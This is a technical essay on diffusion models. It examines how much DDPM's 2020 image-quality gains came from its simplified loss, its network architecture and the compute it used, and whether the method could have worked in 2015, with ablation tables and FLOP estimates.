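The sampling algorithm starts from a standard Gaussian x₁₀₀₀ and computes, for t = 1,000 down to 1,

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) + σₜ z

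with fresh noise z at every step except the last. Suppose a colour value is 0.80 at step 500 and the network estimates its noise draw as 0.90. The formula subtracts 0.0105 × 0.90 and multiplies by 1.005, giving a mean of 0.795. With σₜ² = βₜ, the new noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. One step therefore changes the value mostly at random, and the small systematic shifts add up over the chain.

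### Predicted noise is the score

Vincent's result shows what the noise predictor has learned. Given x₀, the noisy image xₜ has a Gaussian density with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱₜ), so its score is −ε/√(1 − ᾱₜ). A network that minimises squared error outputs the average ε for each noisy image, and therefore

∇ log q(xₜ) = −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The scaling factor between a DDPM's noise prediction and the score depends only on the noise schedule. It is 3.1 at step 100 and 1.04 at step 500. Anyone with a trained DDPM can therefore get a score from its noise prediction with one division, and the reverse conversion works for NCSN.

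Replacing the noise with the score, written s, turns the sampling formula into

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ + βₜ · s ) + σₜ z

The DDPM sampling step resembles a Langevin update, as Ho and colleagues point out. When σₜ² = βₜ, a Langevin step with the same amount of noise would move half as far along the score. Langevin dynamics stays at one noise level, while a DDPM step also has to reach the next lower one. It does this through the extra movement along the score and the slight enlargement by 1/√αₜ.

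### What dropping the weights changed

The noise schedule determines the weights wₜ. Ho and colleagues raised βₜ in equal increments from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. With a reverse variance of βₜ, the weight simplifies to βₜ / (2αₜ(1 − ᾱₜ)). The values below are calculated from this formula. The simplified loss sets every weight to 1.

| Step t | Original image kept | Noise (standard deviation) | Weight in the bound | Relative to step 500 |
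|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.015 | 0.273 | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.044 | 0.074 | 13 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.0101 | 1.8 |
| 259 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.0053 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.0055 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.0102 | 1.9 |

An error at step 2 is weighted about fifty times as heavily as the same error at step 500, halfway through the chain. For data of variance 1, noise already makes up 92% of the variance by step 500. Signal and noise contribute equally at step 259, and comparing step 2 with that step gives a similar ratio of 52. The choice of reverse variance matters more. With the smaller of the two variances that Ho and colleagues considered, the weight at step 2 rises to 0.60 and its ratio to the weight at step 500 rises to about 109.

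The weights fall quickly at first, reach their minimum near step 350 and then double by the end of the chain. Sums over ranges of steps show the overall balance better than the extreme weight at step 2. Steps 2 to 100 carry about a third of the bound's total weight, compared with a tenth under the simplified loss. Steps 2 to 10 alone carry roughly 13%, compared with 0.9%.

The bound's emphasis is correct for measuring how many bits it takes to store an image exactly. At step 2 the noise amounts to about two levels on the 0 to 255 colour scale, which is hard to distinguish from real texture. A code that must reproduce every pixel needs extra bits for each mistake, even though a viewer would not notice the difference.

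Ho and colleagues report that the KL terms of the finished CIFAR-10 model total 1.78 bits per dimension. About 1.66 of those bits come from the last hundred reverse steps, when the large shapes are already in place. Over those steps, the typical error in the best guess at the image falls from 12 colour levels to about 1.

Ho and colleagues attribute the gain in image quality to lowering the weight on nearly clean images, which they say focuses training on harder denoising tasks at higher noise. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it on its own.

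### Where DDPM differs from NCSN

Both methods train one network to remove Gaussian noise at many levels, and both losses give equal weight at every level to the error in predicting the unit-variance noise. The remaining differences are in the noising process and the sampler.

| | NCSN | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of colour values | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Noisy image | x₀ + σε | √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε |
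| Noise levels | 10 | 1,000 |
| Network output | score | noise |
| Updates per level | 100 | 1 |
| Step sizes when sampling | chosen separately | derived from βₜ |
| Bound on log probability | not part of training | available |

DDPM shrinks the image as it adds noise, so that the network's inputs stay on a similar scale. NCSN adds noise without shrinking the image, so the standard deviation of its inputs grows with the noise level σ. On CIFAR-10, it rises about fourfold between the weakest and the strongest noise. The standard deviation of DDPM's inputs also rises, because its colour values start with a standard deviation near 0.5 rather than 1, but it only doubles.

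The rescaling is mostly a convenience, since dividing DDPM's noisy image by √ᾱₜ puts it in NCSN's form. The two methods differ more in their noise levels. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, DDPM's noise levels after this division range from 0.005 to about 79, while NCSN's strongest noise is 1. Roughly 600 of DDPM's 1,000 steps use stronger noise than NCSN ever does.

At NCSN's highest noise level, σ = 1, the noise does not completely hide an image whose values lie between 0 and 1. If two photographs have average brightness 0.3 and 0.6, averaging over 3,072 colour values reduces the independent noise to 0.018, so the two remain easy to tell apart. On DDPM's final step, the same difference in brightness shrinks to about a fifth of the averaged noise. Ho and colleagues calculate that the mismatch between their fully noised images and a standard Gaussian is around 0.00001 bits per dimension.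 DDPM can therefore start from pure noise and still give the network inputs like those it trained on. NCSN starts from uniform noise, which differs from real images with σ = 1 noise added, and relies on the first Langevin updates to correct the error.

The step sizes in DDPM's sampler follow from the same βₜ that define the forward process, a schedule Ho and colleagues picked by hand. In NCSN, the step sizes are chosen separately after training, though Song and Ermon found that a tenfold range generally worked. NCSN's loss trains the network to estimate scores accurately, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the images a particular sampler produces from them. Ho and colleagues emphasise that variational training fits the sampling chain itself. This is strictly true of the full variational bound. When they drop the bound's weights, training still fits each step of the chain but no longer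 maximises the bound on the probability of the result.

NCSN and DDPM also differ slightly at the end of sampling. NCSN's last Langevin update leaves faint noise in the image. *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), the follow-up to NCSN, notes that another group had looked at adding one more denoising step. DDPM's original design already includes such a step, because its final output is the predicted mean with no noise added.

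### How new each step was

The most recent theorem behind DDPM's objective is Vincent's, from 2011. Hyvärinen's score matching paper dates from 2005, and Langevin dynamics from 1908. The closed form for xₜ and the posterior mean follow from Gaussian algebra, and the 2015 bound already used the posterior given the clean image.

The training shortcut was implicit in that bound too. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wrote each of its terms as an average over x₀ and xₜ alone, so evaluating it does not require simulating the steps between them. Song and Ermon evidently missed this, although they were working on a closely related method. In 2019 they described the 2015 method as hard to scale because it "needs to simulate chains with thousands of steps at training time".

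Noise prediction was close to what the 2015 network already did. That network output a target z for each pixel and set the mean to (1 − Σ) · x + Σ · z. For small βₜ, DDPM's mean is approximately (1 + βₜ/2) · xₜ + βₜ · s, where s is the score. Setting Σ = βₜ and equating the two gives z = 1.5xₜ + s, so a perfectly trained 2015 network would have output the score plus a multiple of its input. But the size of the score varies widely between steps. On DDPM's schedule it is typically about 67 at step 2 and 1.04 at step 500, whereas the noise ε has a standard deviation of 1 at every step. Predicting ε therefore gave the network a target of constant scale, which was more a practical change than a mathematical one.

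The equal weights came from NCSN, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge the parallel. They proved that each term of the 2015 bound is denoising score matching with a particular weight, a connection they call novel and one of their primary contributions. The derivation takes about a page, and it gave them a reason to try NCSN's weighting in a diffusion model. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had mentioned score matching and Langevin dynamics as related work in 2015.

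Song and Ermon's 2019 contribution was harder to derive from earlier work. Vincent's theorem covers a single noise level, so they had to recognize why one level fails and devise a sampler that uses many. Earlier work had come close. Song and Ermon cite a 2014 method that varied the noise while training denoising autoencoders, but to improve classification. Generative stochastic networks used denoising autoencoders to build a sampling chain, but often started it near a training image. Two methods from 2017, infusion training and variational walkback, used several noise levels to generate images, but the images tended to be blurry.

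Song and Ermon contrast the blurry samples from earlier methods trained on a variational bound with the results of their own score-based objective. The objective can't be the whole explanation, because a DDPM trained on the full bound still reached a better FID than NCSN. The earlier methods also used different networks, which may partly explain the blur.

The equations therefore support the claim that the method was essentially complete in 2015, because it lacked only a substitution, a change of weights and a connection to work already in print. They are much less useful for predicting how large an effect those pieces should have. With a flexible enough network, the loss at every noise level can reach its own minimum at once, so any set of positive weights leads to the same solution. Song and Ermon use this argument to justify choosing the weights freely. Reweighting helps only because a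 real network has limited capacity and training time, and so must trade accuracy at one noise level for accuracy at another. How much the simplified loss helps therefore depends on the network and the training run.

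## Experiments that separate the new objective from the new network

DDPM combined a new training objective with a new network, so its FID of 3.17 doesn't show how much each contributed. However, Ho and colleagues trained the same network on older versions of the objective. Other researchers later varied the loss weights, the network and the predicted quantity in models descended from DDPM.

### The DDPM ablation

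Ho and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. They trained one U-Net design on CIFAR-10, without class labels, to predict either the mean of the next reverse step or the added noise. With each target they tried the full variational bound with learned variances, the full bound with fixed variances, and an unweighted squared error.

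| Network predicts | Training objective | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | full bound, learned variances | 7.28 | 23.69 |
| mean | full bound, fixed variances | 8.06 | 13.22 |
| mean | plain squared error | unstable | unstable |
| noise | full bound, learned variances | unstable | unstable |
| noise | full bound, fixed variances | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| noise | plain squared error (simplified loss) | 9.46 | 3.17 |

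Noise prediction by itself changed little. With the full bound and fixed variances, it slightly worsened both FID, from 13.22 to 13.51, and the Inception score, from 8.06 to 7.67. Dropping the bound's weights while still predicting the noise cut FID from 13.51 to 3.17.

Later papers tend to give noise prediction more credit than the ablation supports. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) calls it a pivotal discovery. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) says it worked best, "especially when combined with a reweighted loss function", but in the ablation it helped only in that combination.

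Dropping the weights was not enough either, since plain squared error on the mean also has no weights and it failed. To compare the two plain losses, the error in the mean can be rewritten as an error in the noise. Squared error on the mean equals squared error on the noise multiplied by

βₜ² / ( αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ) )

On DDPM's schedule, this factor is about six times as large at step 1,000 as at step 2, so the failed objective weighted nearly clean images even less than the simplified loss did.

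The scale of the target is a more likely cause. At step 500, an error of 0.01 in the mean is little more than one colour level, but it corresponds to an error of 0.95 in the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. A network that copies its input therefore has a tiny squared error on the mean, even if it has learned almost nothing about the noise. The noise target keeps a constant scale, which Lai and colleagues say makes explicit weights unnecessary. The score of 3.17 thus depended on combining the noise target with equal weights.

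Fixing the variances also lowered FID, from 23.69 to 13.22 for the network that predicted the mean. This counts as a reformulation because it removes an output from the network and needs no extra compute. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had used entropy bounds in 2015 to show that there was little to learn about the variance over most of the chain.

Each score is the best reached during a single training run, so the gap between 13.22 and 13.51 means little. Most of the tuning was for sample quality on CIFAR-10, and the chosen settings may have suited the simplified loss better than the full bound. The tuning is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference in FID, but it could have exaggerated it.

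### What the network contributed

DDPM's U-Net follows the layout of PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that has to mask later pixels while it predicts earlier ones. Ho and colleagues removed the mask because a denoiser can use the whole noisy image. Their CIFAR-10 network has 35.7 million parameters and processes feature maps at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, with two residual blocks at each. Every block receives the step number, and the network applies self-attention at 16 by 16.

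Most of these parts were newer than the first diffusion paper.

| Part | Purpose | First published |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | combines overall layout with fine detail | 2015 |
| Wide residual blocks | let a deep network train reliably | 2016 |
| PixelCNN++ layout | applies both to image generation | 2017 |
| Transformer-style attention and position embedding | link distant regions and encode the step number | 2017 |
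| Group normalisation | keeps the network's internal values on a steady scale | 2018 |
| Weight averaging | smooths out fluctuations late in training | around 1990 |

DDPM keeps a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last 10,000 updates and generates images from that average. It also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Without dropout, the CIFAR-10 samples were worse and showed signs of overfitting.

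Nobody could have built this network in early 2015. By 2018 every part had been published, and a similar network was possible in 2017, because group normalisation replaced PixelCNN++'s normalisation only to simplify the code. The lack of this architecture can therefore explain poor images in 2015 and 2016, but can't easily explain the last two or three years of the lag.

The version closest to the 2015 recipe predicts the mean, trains on the full bound and learns the variances. Its FID of 23.69 falls between NCSN's 25.32 and the 21.7 of SNGAN, a 2018 GAN, but its Inception score of 7.28 is lower than both models' scores. With fixed variances, the old objective reached an FID of 13.22. Among the other models without class labels in Ho and colleagues' comparison, only StyleGAN2 + ADA had a better FID. The old objective also beat BigGAN, which uses labels and scored 14.73.

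So the new network and training recipe had already produced respectable results with the old objective before the simplified loss improved them further. How much they improved the results is unknown, because the original 2015 model has no published FID to compare with the ablation's 23.69. The ablation's version also differs from the original in its noise schedule, optimiser and treatment of whole-number pixel values.

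### The gain in likelihood had another cause

The simplified loss made DDPM slightly worse on bits per dimension, at 3.75 compared with 3.70 for the full bound, so it cannot explain DDPM's improvement over the corrected 2015 figure of 4.20. The network, the noise schedule and the handling of pixel values are still possible explanations.

In *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021), Kingma, Salimans and colleagues found that the noise schedule can matter a great deal. They used the full bound to train both a noise-predicting network and the noise levels of the cleanest and noisiest images in the chain. They also gave the network Fourier features, extra input channels of the form sin(2ⁿπz) and cos(2ⁿπz), where z is a noisy pixel value. These amplify tiny differences in colour. The model reached 2.65 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, beating the previous best of 2.80 from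 an autoregressive model.

With DDPM's fixed schedule in place of the learned one, the same model stayed above 4 bits per dimension. On that schedule, the cleanest noisy image has a log signal-to-noise ratio of about 8, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 2.3 colour levels, enough to hide a pixel's original whole-number value. The learned schedule raised the log ratio to 13.3, or noise of about 0.17 levels, so the original value is nearly always clear. DDPM itself scored 3.70 with the fixed schedule because its network also helps convert the faintly noisy image to whole-number pixel values. Kingma and colleagues handled that step one pixel at a time, without the network.

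Diffusion models trained on the full variational bound, which DDPM had dropped to get better images, ranked first on likelihood, the measure the bound was designed for. This took six years and required a better network and a change at the ends of the noise schedule.

### Later tests of the loss weights

Kingma and colleagues also tested how the loss weights affect image quality. Their CIFAR-10 model, tuned for likelihood, had an FID of 7.41. Switching to DDPM's loss weights improved it to 4.0 without further tuning for image quality. Their network resembled DDPM's but did not shrink and enlarge images as a U-Net does, so the benefit of the weights does not depend on that feature.

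Reweighting roughly halved FID this time, whereas in DDPM it had cut FID to a quarter. A model trained on the full bound could also achieve a much better FID than the 13.51 in DDPM's ablation, so some of the gap between the two objectives there evidently came from how Ho and colleagues trained on the bound.

Random fluctuation in the training signal may be part of the reason. Each update estimates the bound from randomly chosen steps, and a few heavily weighted steps can make that estimate vary widely. Kingma and colleagues rescaled several schedules to the same endpoints, so that the bound had the same value for each, and measured the variance of the estimate. It was 31.6 for DDPM's schedule and 0.53 for their learned one, and they report that reducing this variance speeds up training. Equal weights could therefore have helped DDPM by steadying its training as well as by directing effort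 toward noisier images.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) give a more detailed breakdown in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. They started from two models by Yang Song and colleagues. The "variance preserving" model (VP) adds noise as DDPM does, while the "variance exploding" model (VE) follows NCSN and adds noise without scaling down the image's pixel values. They made five cumulative changes to the training and used the same deterministic sampler throughout. The table gives FID for CIFAR-10 without labels and for FFHQ, a set of face photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels.

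| Training setup | VP, CIFAR-10 | VE, CIFAR-10 | VP, faces | VE, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.01 | 3.77 | 3.39 | 25.95 |
| + adjusted hyperparameters | 2.51 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 22.53 |
| + capacity moved to high-resolution layers | 2.31 | 2.83 | 2.78 | 41.62 |
| + new input and output scaling | 2.29 | 3.10 | 2.94 | 3.39 |
| + new loss and noise distribution | 2.05 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 2.81 |
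| + data augmentation | 1.97 | 1.98 | 2.39 | 2.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the new loss accounts for about a quarter of the VP model's total improvement and more than half of the VE model's. The VP model's largest single gain, 0.50 of a total of 1.04, came from tuning hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which takes experiments but no new ideas.

The biggest change in the table came from rescaling. Write F for the network, x for an image with noise of standard deviation σ, and D for the estimate of the clean image. Karras and colleagues set

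D(x; σ) = c_skip(σ) · x + c_out(σ) · F( c_in(σ) · x ; c_noise(σ) )

The factor c_in gives the input a variance of 1 at every noise level, and c_out does the same for the training target. c_skip lets the network predict something close to the noise when the noise is faint and something close to the clean image when the noise is strong. The original VE model fed unscaled images to its network, with noise up to 100 on data whose standard deviation is about 0.5. Rescaling cut its FID on faces from 41.62 to 3.39. The three factors add only a few multiplications per pixel, so the reformulation needed practically no extra compute. It brought no comparable improvement for the VP model, whose inputs were already scaled, or for the VE model on CIFAR-10.

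Karras and colleagues also dropped DDPM's uniform choice of steps. They argue that very faint noise is hard to identify and irrelevant to the image, while very strong noise leaves the network little to do but predict an average image. About two thirds of their training examples have noise between 0.09 and 1.0, on a colour scale from −1 to 1, compared with only about a quarter under DDPM.

In the last two rows, the VP and VE models differ only in network architecture, and they score 1.97 and 1.98 on CIFAR-10. The choice between two good networks made almost no difference on that dataset once the formulation was the same. But both networks came after DDPM, so this result doesn't show that a network from 2015 would have done as well.

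### Why a weighted loss is still close to the 2015 bound

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that some of these losses differ little from the original objective, the variational bound (also called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO). They proved that if the weight relative to the bound never falls as the noise increases, the weighted loss equals the ordinary bound on training images with added Gaussian noise.

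The argument splits the weights, which rise with the noise level, into steps. Each step adds a constant weight to every noise level above some threshold. The loss under that constant weight is the ordinary bound for an image that already contains the threshold amount of noise. Adding up the steps therefore gives an average of ordinary bounds over images with different amounts of noise, where the height of each step sets how often its amount of noise occurs.

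DDPM's simplified loss meets the condition for only part of its chain, because its weights relative to the bound rise until about step 350 and then fall by roughly half. Over the cleaner steps, the loss behaves like the 2015 objective applied to slightly noisy photographs, so the model no longer has to account for every faint detail of the originals. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) restates the proof and discusses an extension to weights that rise and fall.

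### How much the network needs to know about the noise level

The 2015 network used the step number only in its readout, while DDPM's uses it in every residual block. If a denoiser needs to know the noise level throughout, this difference alone could have limited the original model's performance. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* by removing the noise level from the input of several modern models and retraining them on CIFAR-10.

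Most of the models still worked without the noise level. Improved DDPM, the 2021 successor to DDPM, worsened from an FID of 3.13 to 5.51, and the model of Karras and colleagues worsened from 1.99 to 3.36. A flow-matching model, which learns the direction from noise to data, improved from 3.01 to 2.61 with a simple sampler. A model that Sun and colleagues designed to work this way scored 2.23.

The noise level can usually be inferred from the noisy image alone. For an image with d values, mixed with noise in the proportions 1 − t and t, Sun and colleagues estimate that the remaining uncertainty about t is around t/√(2d). With 3,072 values and t = 0.5, that is only 0.006.

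DDIM, a faster way of sampling from a DDPM-style model, failed badly when it ran without fresh noise, and its score worsened from 3.99 to 40.90. With fresh noise at each of 1,000 steps, the score worsened only from 3.18 to 5.41. The 2015 model and DDPM both add fresh noise while sampling, which can cancel earlier mistakes, so this failure probably does not apply to them.

The crude use of the step number in 2015 was therefore probably a minor handicap, provided that the rest of the network could infer the noise level without it. *The Geometry of Noise: Why Diffusion Models Don't Need Noise Conditioning* (2026) returns to the question of whether the network needs to be given the noise level, which suggests that the question is not fully settled.

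### When predicting noise helps and when it fails

A network can also predict the clean image, and the noise can then be calculated by subtraction. Ho and colleagues tried this early on and got worse samples. Sun and colleagues found the same with Improved DDPM, which scored 5.64 when it predicted the clean image and 3.13 when it predicted the noise (lower is better).

Li and He showed that this ranking depends on the network. They used a plain Transformer that cuts each image into square patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers. It predicted the clean image, the noise or the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. Any of these can be converted into the others, so they could measure the loss on any of the three, whichever one the network predicted. They trained all nine combinations of prediction and loss on ImageNet with class labels and guidance, at two image sizes.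 The entries are FIDs.

| Loss measured on | 64×64: predict image | 64×64: predict noise | 64×64: predict velocity | 256×256: predict image | 256×256: predict noise | 256×256: predict velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean image | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.12 | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 |
| noise | 3.56 | 4.02 | 3.76 | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 |
| velocity | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |

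At the small size, the choice of loss matters more than the choice of target. The average FID over the three targets is 6.03 for the loss on the clean image, 3.78 for the loss on the noise and 3.55 for the loss on the velocity. The averages for the three targets differ by only 0.33. Changing the form of the loss changes the weight on each noise level, so this agrees with DDPM's ablation, where the large gain also came from the weights. The loss on the clean image puts most of its weight on very noisy images and did worst, which suggests that a loss can put too much weight on them, just as the full bound puts too much on nearly clean images.

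At the large size, the network works with all three losses when it predicts the clean image and with none when it predicts the noise. Each patch now contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, compared with 48 before. Photographs have a lot of regularity, so a network can describe a clean patch with far fewer numbers. Random noise has no regularity, so to predict it the network has to carry all 768 values through layers that are only 768 wide and must also hold other information.

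Li and He illustrated this with two-dimensional data embedded in a 512-dimensional space. A small network with 256-unit hidden layers produced reasonable samples only when it predicted the clean data. In the image model, noise prediction still failed when they adjusted the amount of noise in training.

U-Nets mostly avoid this bottleneck. Their first layer commonly turns the three colour values of each pixel into 128 numbers, and their long shortcut connections carry fine detail past the middle of the network. According to Li and He, Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho found in 2022 that eight of nine similar combinations worked reasonably well on CIFAR-10 with a U-Net. So noise prediction was a good choice in 2020 partly because DDPM had the right kind of network for it. The reformulation and the architecture can't be given separate shares of the credit, because the value of one depended on the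 other.

The 2015 network is hard to place on either side of this line. Its convolutional layers kept a full-size copy of the image, which should have let the noise through, but its fully connected layers, if they were narrower than the image, would have had the same problem as the small network in Li and He's test.

### The missing control experiment

None of these experiments trains the 2015 network with the 2020 loss. A full comparison needs four models, pairing each network with each objective. DDPM's ablation covers the new network, with an FID of 23.69 under the old objective and 3.17 under the new one. Both pairings with the old network, including the original 2015 combination, lack FID scores.

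The experiment is feasible because the 2015 code is public. All four models would need the same noise schedule, sampler and training length. Repeating the comparison with a training budget that was realistic in 2015 would also help. If the old network with the simplified loss reached an FID below 10, changing the objective would have been enough to produce good images in 2015. If its FID stayed above 25, the method also needed a better network.

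NCSN is the nearest substitute. Its 2019 loss already weighted the noise error equally at every level, but its network was a different relative of the U-Net, without self-attention. It scored 25.32, about the same as DDPM's network trained on the old objective and far worse than DDPM's 3.17 with both changes. This suggests that neither change was enough on its own. But NCSN also had only ten noise levels, a lower maximum noise level and a different sampler, so its network may not be the main reason for the gap.

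## How much compute the 2020 result needed

A laboratory that had DDPM's network and loss in 2015 would still have needed enough compute to train the model. Published figures are enough to estimate the compute used for the CIFAR-10 run that achieved an FID of 3.17, and a university group could have obtained that much in 2015. The 256-by-256-pixel images in the same paper needed far more, and the compute used in the experiments that led to the final design is harder to establish.

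### The operation count

Ho and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 800,000 steps on batches of 128 images. That makes 102.4 million noisy images, or about 2,050 passes over the 50,000 training images. The run took 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, a Google machine with eight processor cores. They describe it as similar to eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of the time.

One pass of one image through DDPM's CIFAR-10 network takes 6.1 billion multiply-adds, according to *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2023). *OBS-Diff* (2025), a later pruning paper, lists the same figure, but it builds on the earlier pruning results, so this may not be an independent count.

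A multiply-add is two floating-point operations, so one pass takes 12.2 billion FLOP. Training also has to work out how each weight should change, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the pass itself. The total per training image is therefore about 36.6 billion FLOP, and the whole run comes to

102.4 million × 36.6 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The running time is consistent with this figure. At 21 steps per second, the TPU was doing about 98 trillion FLOP per second. Google rated the machine at 420 trillion, so it ran at about 23% of its peak speed, which is believable for a small network.

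Sampling gives a second check that doesn't depend on the rule of thumb about training. The TPU generated 256 images in 17 seconds, with 1,000 passes per image. That works out to 184 trillion FLOP per second, or 44% of its peak.

*Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) provides a third check, from a different machine. It reports that a DDPM takes around 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one Nvidia 2080 Ti, a gaming GPU. If the network was the same, the card sustained 8.5 trillion FLOP per second, about 63% of its nominal peak. Doubling the count of 6.1 billion operations would put that above 100%, so the true count must be less than twice as high. If the true count is lower than 6.1 billion, the run used even less compute.

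### The same run on 2015 hardware

Nvidia's Titan X, released in March 2015, was among the fastest single GPUs of that year. Each of its 3,072 cores could do one multiply-add (two FLOP) per cycle at about a billion cycles per second, which gave the card a peak of 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. The table shows how long DDPM's CIFAR-10 run would have taken at three levels of utilisation. The figures for four cards are slightly optimistic because they are calculated as if the cards shared the work perfectly.

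| Utilisation | One Titan X | Four Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 days | 9 days |
| 30% | 24 days | 6 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 3.5 days |

Training runs from the period suggest that 30% utilisation is about right. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. It took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 31% of what the two cards could have done at peak speed in that time. VGG, a 2014 image classifier, trained for two to three weeks on four Titan Black cards. Its 16-layer version took about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, counted the same way as DDPM's, which gives a utilisation of 24% to 36%.

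Memory would have been tight but manageable on a Titan X, which had 12 GB. DDPM's weights, their gradients, the optimiser's two running averages and the averaged copy of the weights need about 0.7 GB. Most of the remaining memory used holds intermediate results, which the program must keep until it has computed the gradients. With 128 channels at full resolution, one layer's output takes 0.5 MB per image, or 67 MB per batch, so a hundred outputs of that size would fill about 7 GB. If the batch had not fitted, the program could have processed it in pieces and added up the gradients, which is the same calculation because group normalisation treats each image separately.

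Training DDPM took about eight times as much compute as training AlexNet in 2012 and less than half as much as training VGG in 2014. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold per year since 2010. At that rate, compute grows eightfold in about 17 months, so a laboratory that kept pace from AlexNet onward would have reached DDPM's level in early 2014. A well-equipped university group could have carried out the final training run when the first diffusion paper came out in 2015, although nobody had yet designed the network.

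DDPM also needed much less compute than the largest GANs. The BigGAN models for 128-by-128 photographs trained on 128 TPU v3 cores for one to two days, using at least 36 times the core-hours of DDPM's CIFAR-10 run. However, BigGAN's CIFAR-10 model was much smaller, and a diffusion model can take longer to train than a GAN on the same data. *Accelerating Diffusion Models via Early Stop of the Diffusion Process* (2022) reports training times for StyleGAN2 and a DDPM on the same eight 2080 Ti cards. On face photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, StyleGAN2 took about 25 hours and the DDPM about 80. At 128 by 128, StyleGAN2 took 183 hours and the DDPM 448.

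### The larger images

The faces, churches and bedrooms in the DDPM paper measure 256 by 256 pixels. The faces come from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the churches and bedrooms come from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene and object. Fang and colleagues count 248.7 billion multiply-adds per pass for these networks, 41 times as many as for CIFAR-10. The table combines that count with the number of steps in each run, and its last column assumes 30% utilisation.

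| Training run | Steps | Training FLOP | Time on the TPU | Time on four Titan X cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 10.6 hours | 6 days |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.5 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 days | 75 days |
| LSUN Church | 1.2 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 days | 6 months |
| LSUN Cat | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 days | 9 months |
| LSUN Bedroom | 2.4 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 12.6 days | 1 year |

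The bedroom run took about 61 times as much compute as the CIFAR-10 run. Ho and colleagues also trained a bedroom model with more than twice as many parameters for 1.15 million steps. It reached an FID of 4.90, compared with 6.36 for the smaller model.

Few laboratories in 2015 would have used four GPUs for a year on an unproven method. Shorter runs would not have helped much at this size. Fang and colleagues trained a slimmer network from scratch on the church photographs for 500,000 steps and got an FID of 40.2. A similar attempt on bedrooms, with 200,000 steps, got 50.3. They describe such models as severely under-fitted.

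This extra compute did not put DDPM ahead of the best GANs in 2020. Its FID on churches was 7.89, compared with 3.86 for StyleGAN2, and Ho and colleagues compare their LSUN samples to those of ProgressiveGAN, an earlier model. The record score came from the run that used less compute, on 32-by-32 images. But a group limited to 2015 hardware would have had trouble producing large, realistic faces, which are easier to admire than such small images.

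### The cost of sampling

Training accounts for only part of the compute, because a researcher also has to generate images to find out whether the model works. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues noted in 2015 that running their method takes one network evaluation per step. For images, that usually meant 1,000 evaluations in both 2015 and 2020.

A standard FID score on CIFAR-10 requires 50,000 generated images. At 17 seconds per batch of 256, generating them takes about 55 minutes on the TPU and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a sixth of the training run and more than AlexNet's entire training. One Titan X at 30% utilisation would have needed nearly four days per score. Ho and colleagues measured sample quality throughout training and reported the best FID, and seven such measurements take more operations than the training.

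GANs generated images much faster. According to Song and colleagues, a DDPM needed 20 hours to generate 50,000 small images, while a GAN needed less than a minute on the same GPU. They estimate that at 256 by 256 pixels, a DDPM would need nearly 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Anyone choosing between the two methods had a practical reason to prefer GANs.

A researcher in 2015 would not have needed to generate 50,000 images to compute FID, which did not exist until 2017. Generating 100 samples would have taken about 11 minutes on one Titan X and would have shown whether the model was producing recognisable objects. Much of the sampling compute was also avoidable. Fang and colleagues got an FID of 4.19 from a pretrained DDPM in only 100 steps, using a faster sampler that Song and colleagues published a few months after DDPM and that requires no retraining.

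Slow sampling probably discouraged people from working on diffusion, and it made careful comparisons time-consuming. It can't explain why good results arrived in 2020, because DDPM still needed 1,000 passes per image. But faster hardware had made the wait tolerable. An evaluation that would have taken four days on a Titan X took less than an hour on the TPU.

### The cost of finding the recipe

Ho and colleagues also had to find the settings for the final run, and their appendix lists part of the search. They considered constant, linear and quadratic noise schedules. They tried four dropout rates as well as no dropout, two optimisers, and training with and without mirrored images. Early on, they tested a network that predicted the clean image. Their ablation of targets and objectives has six entries.

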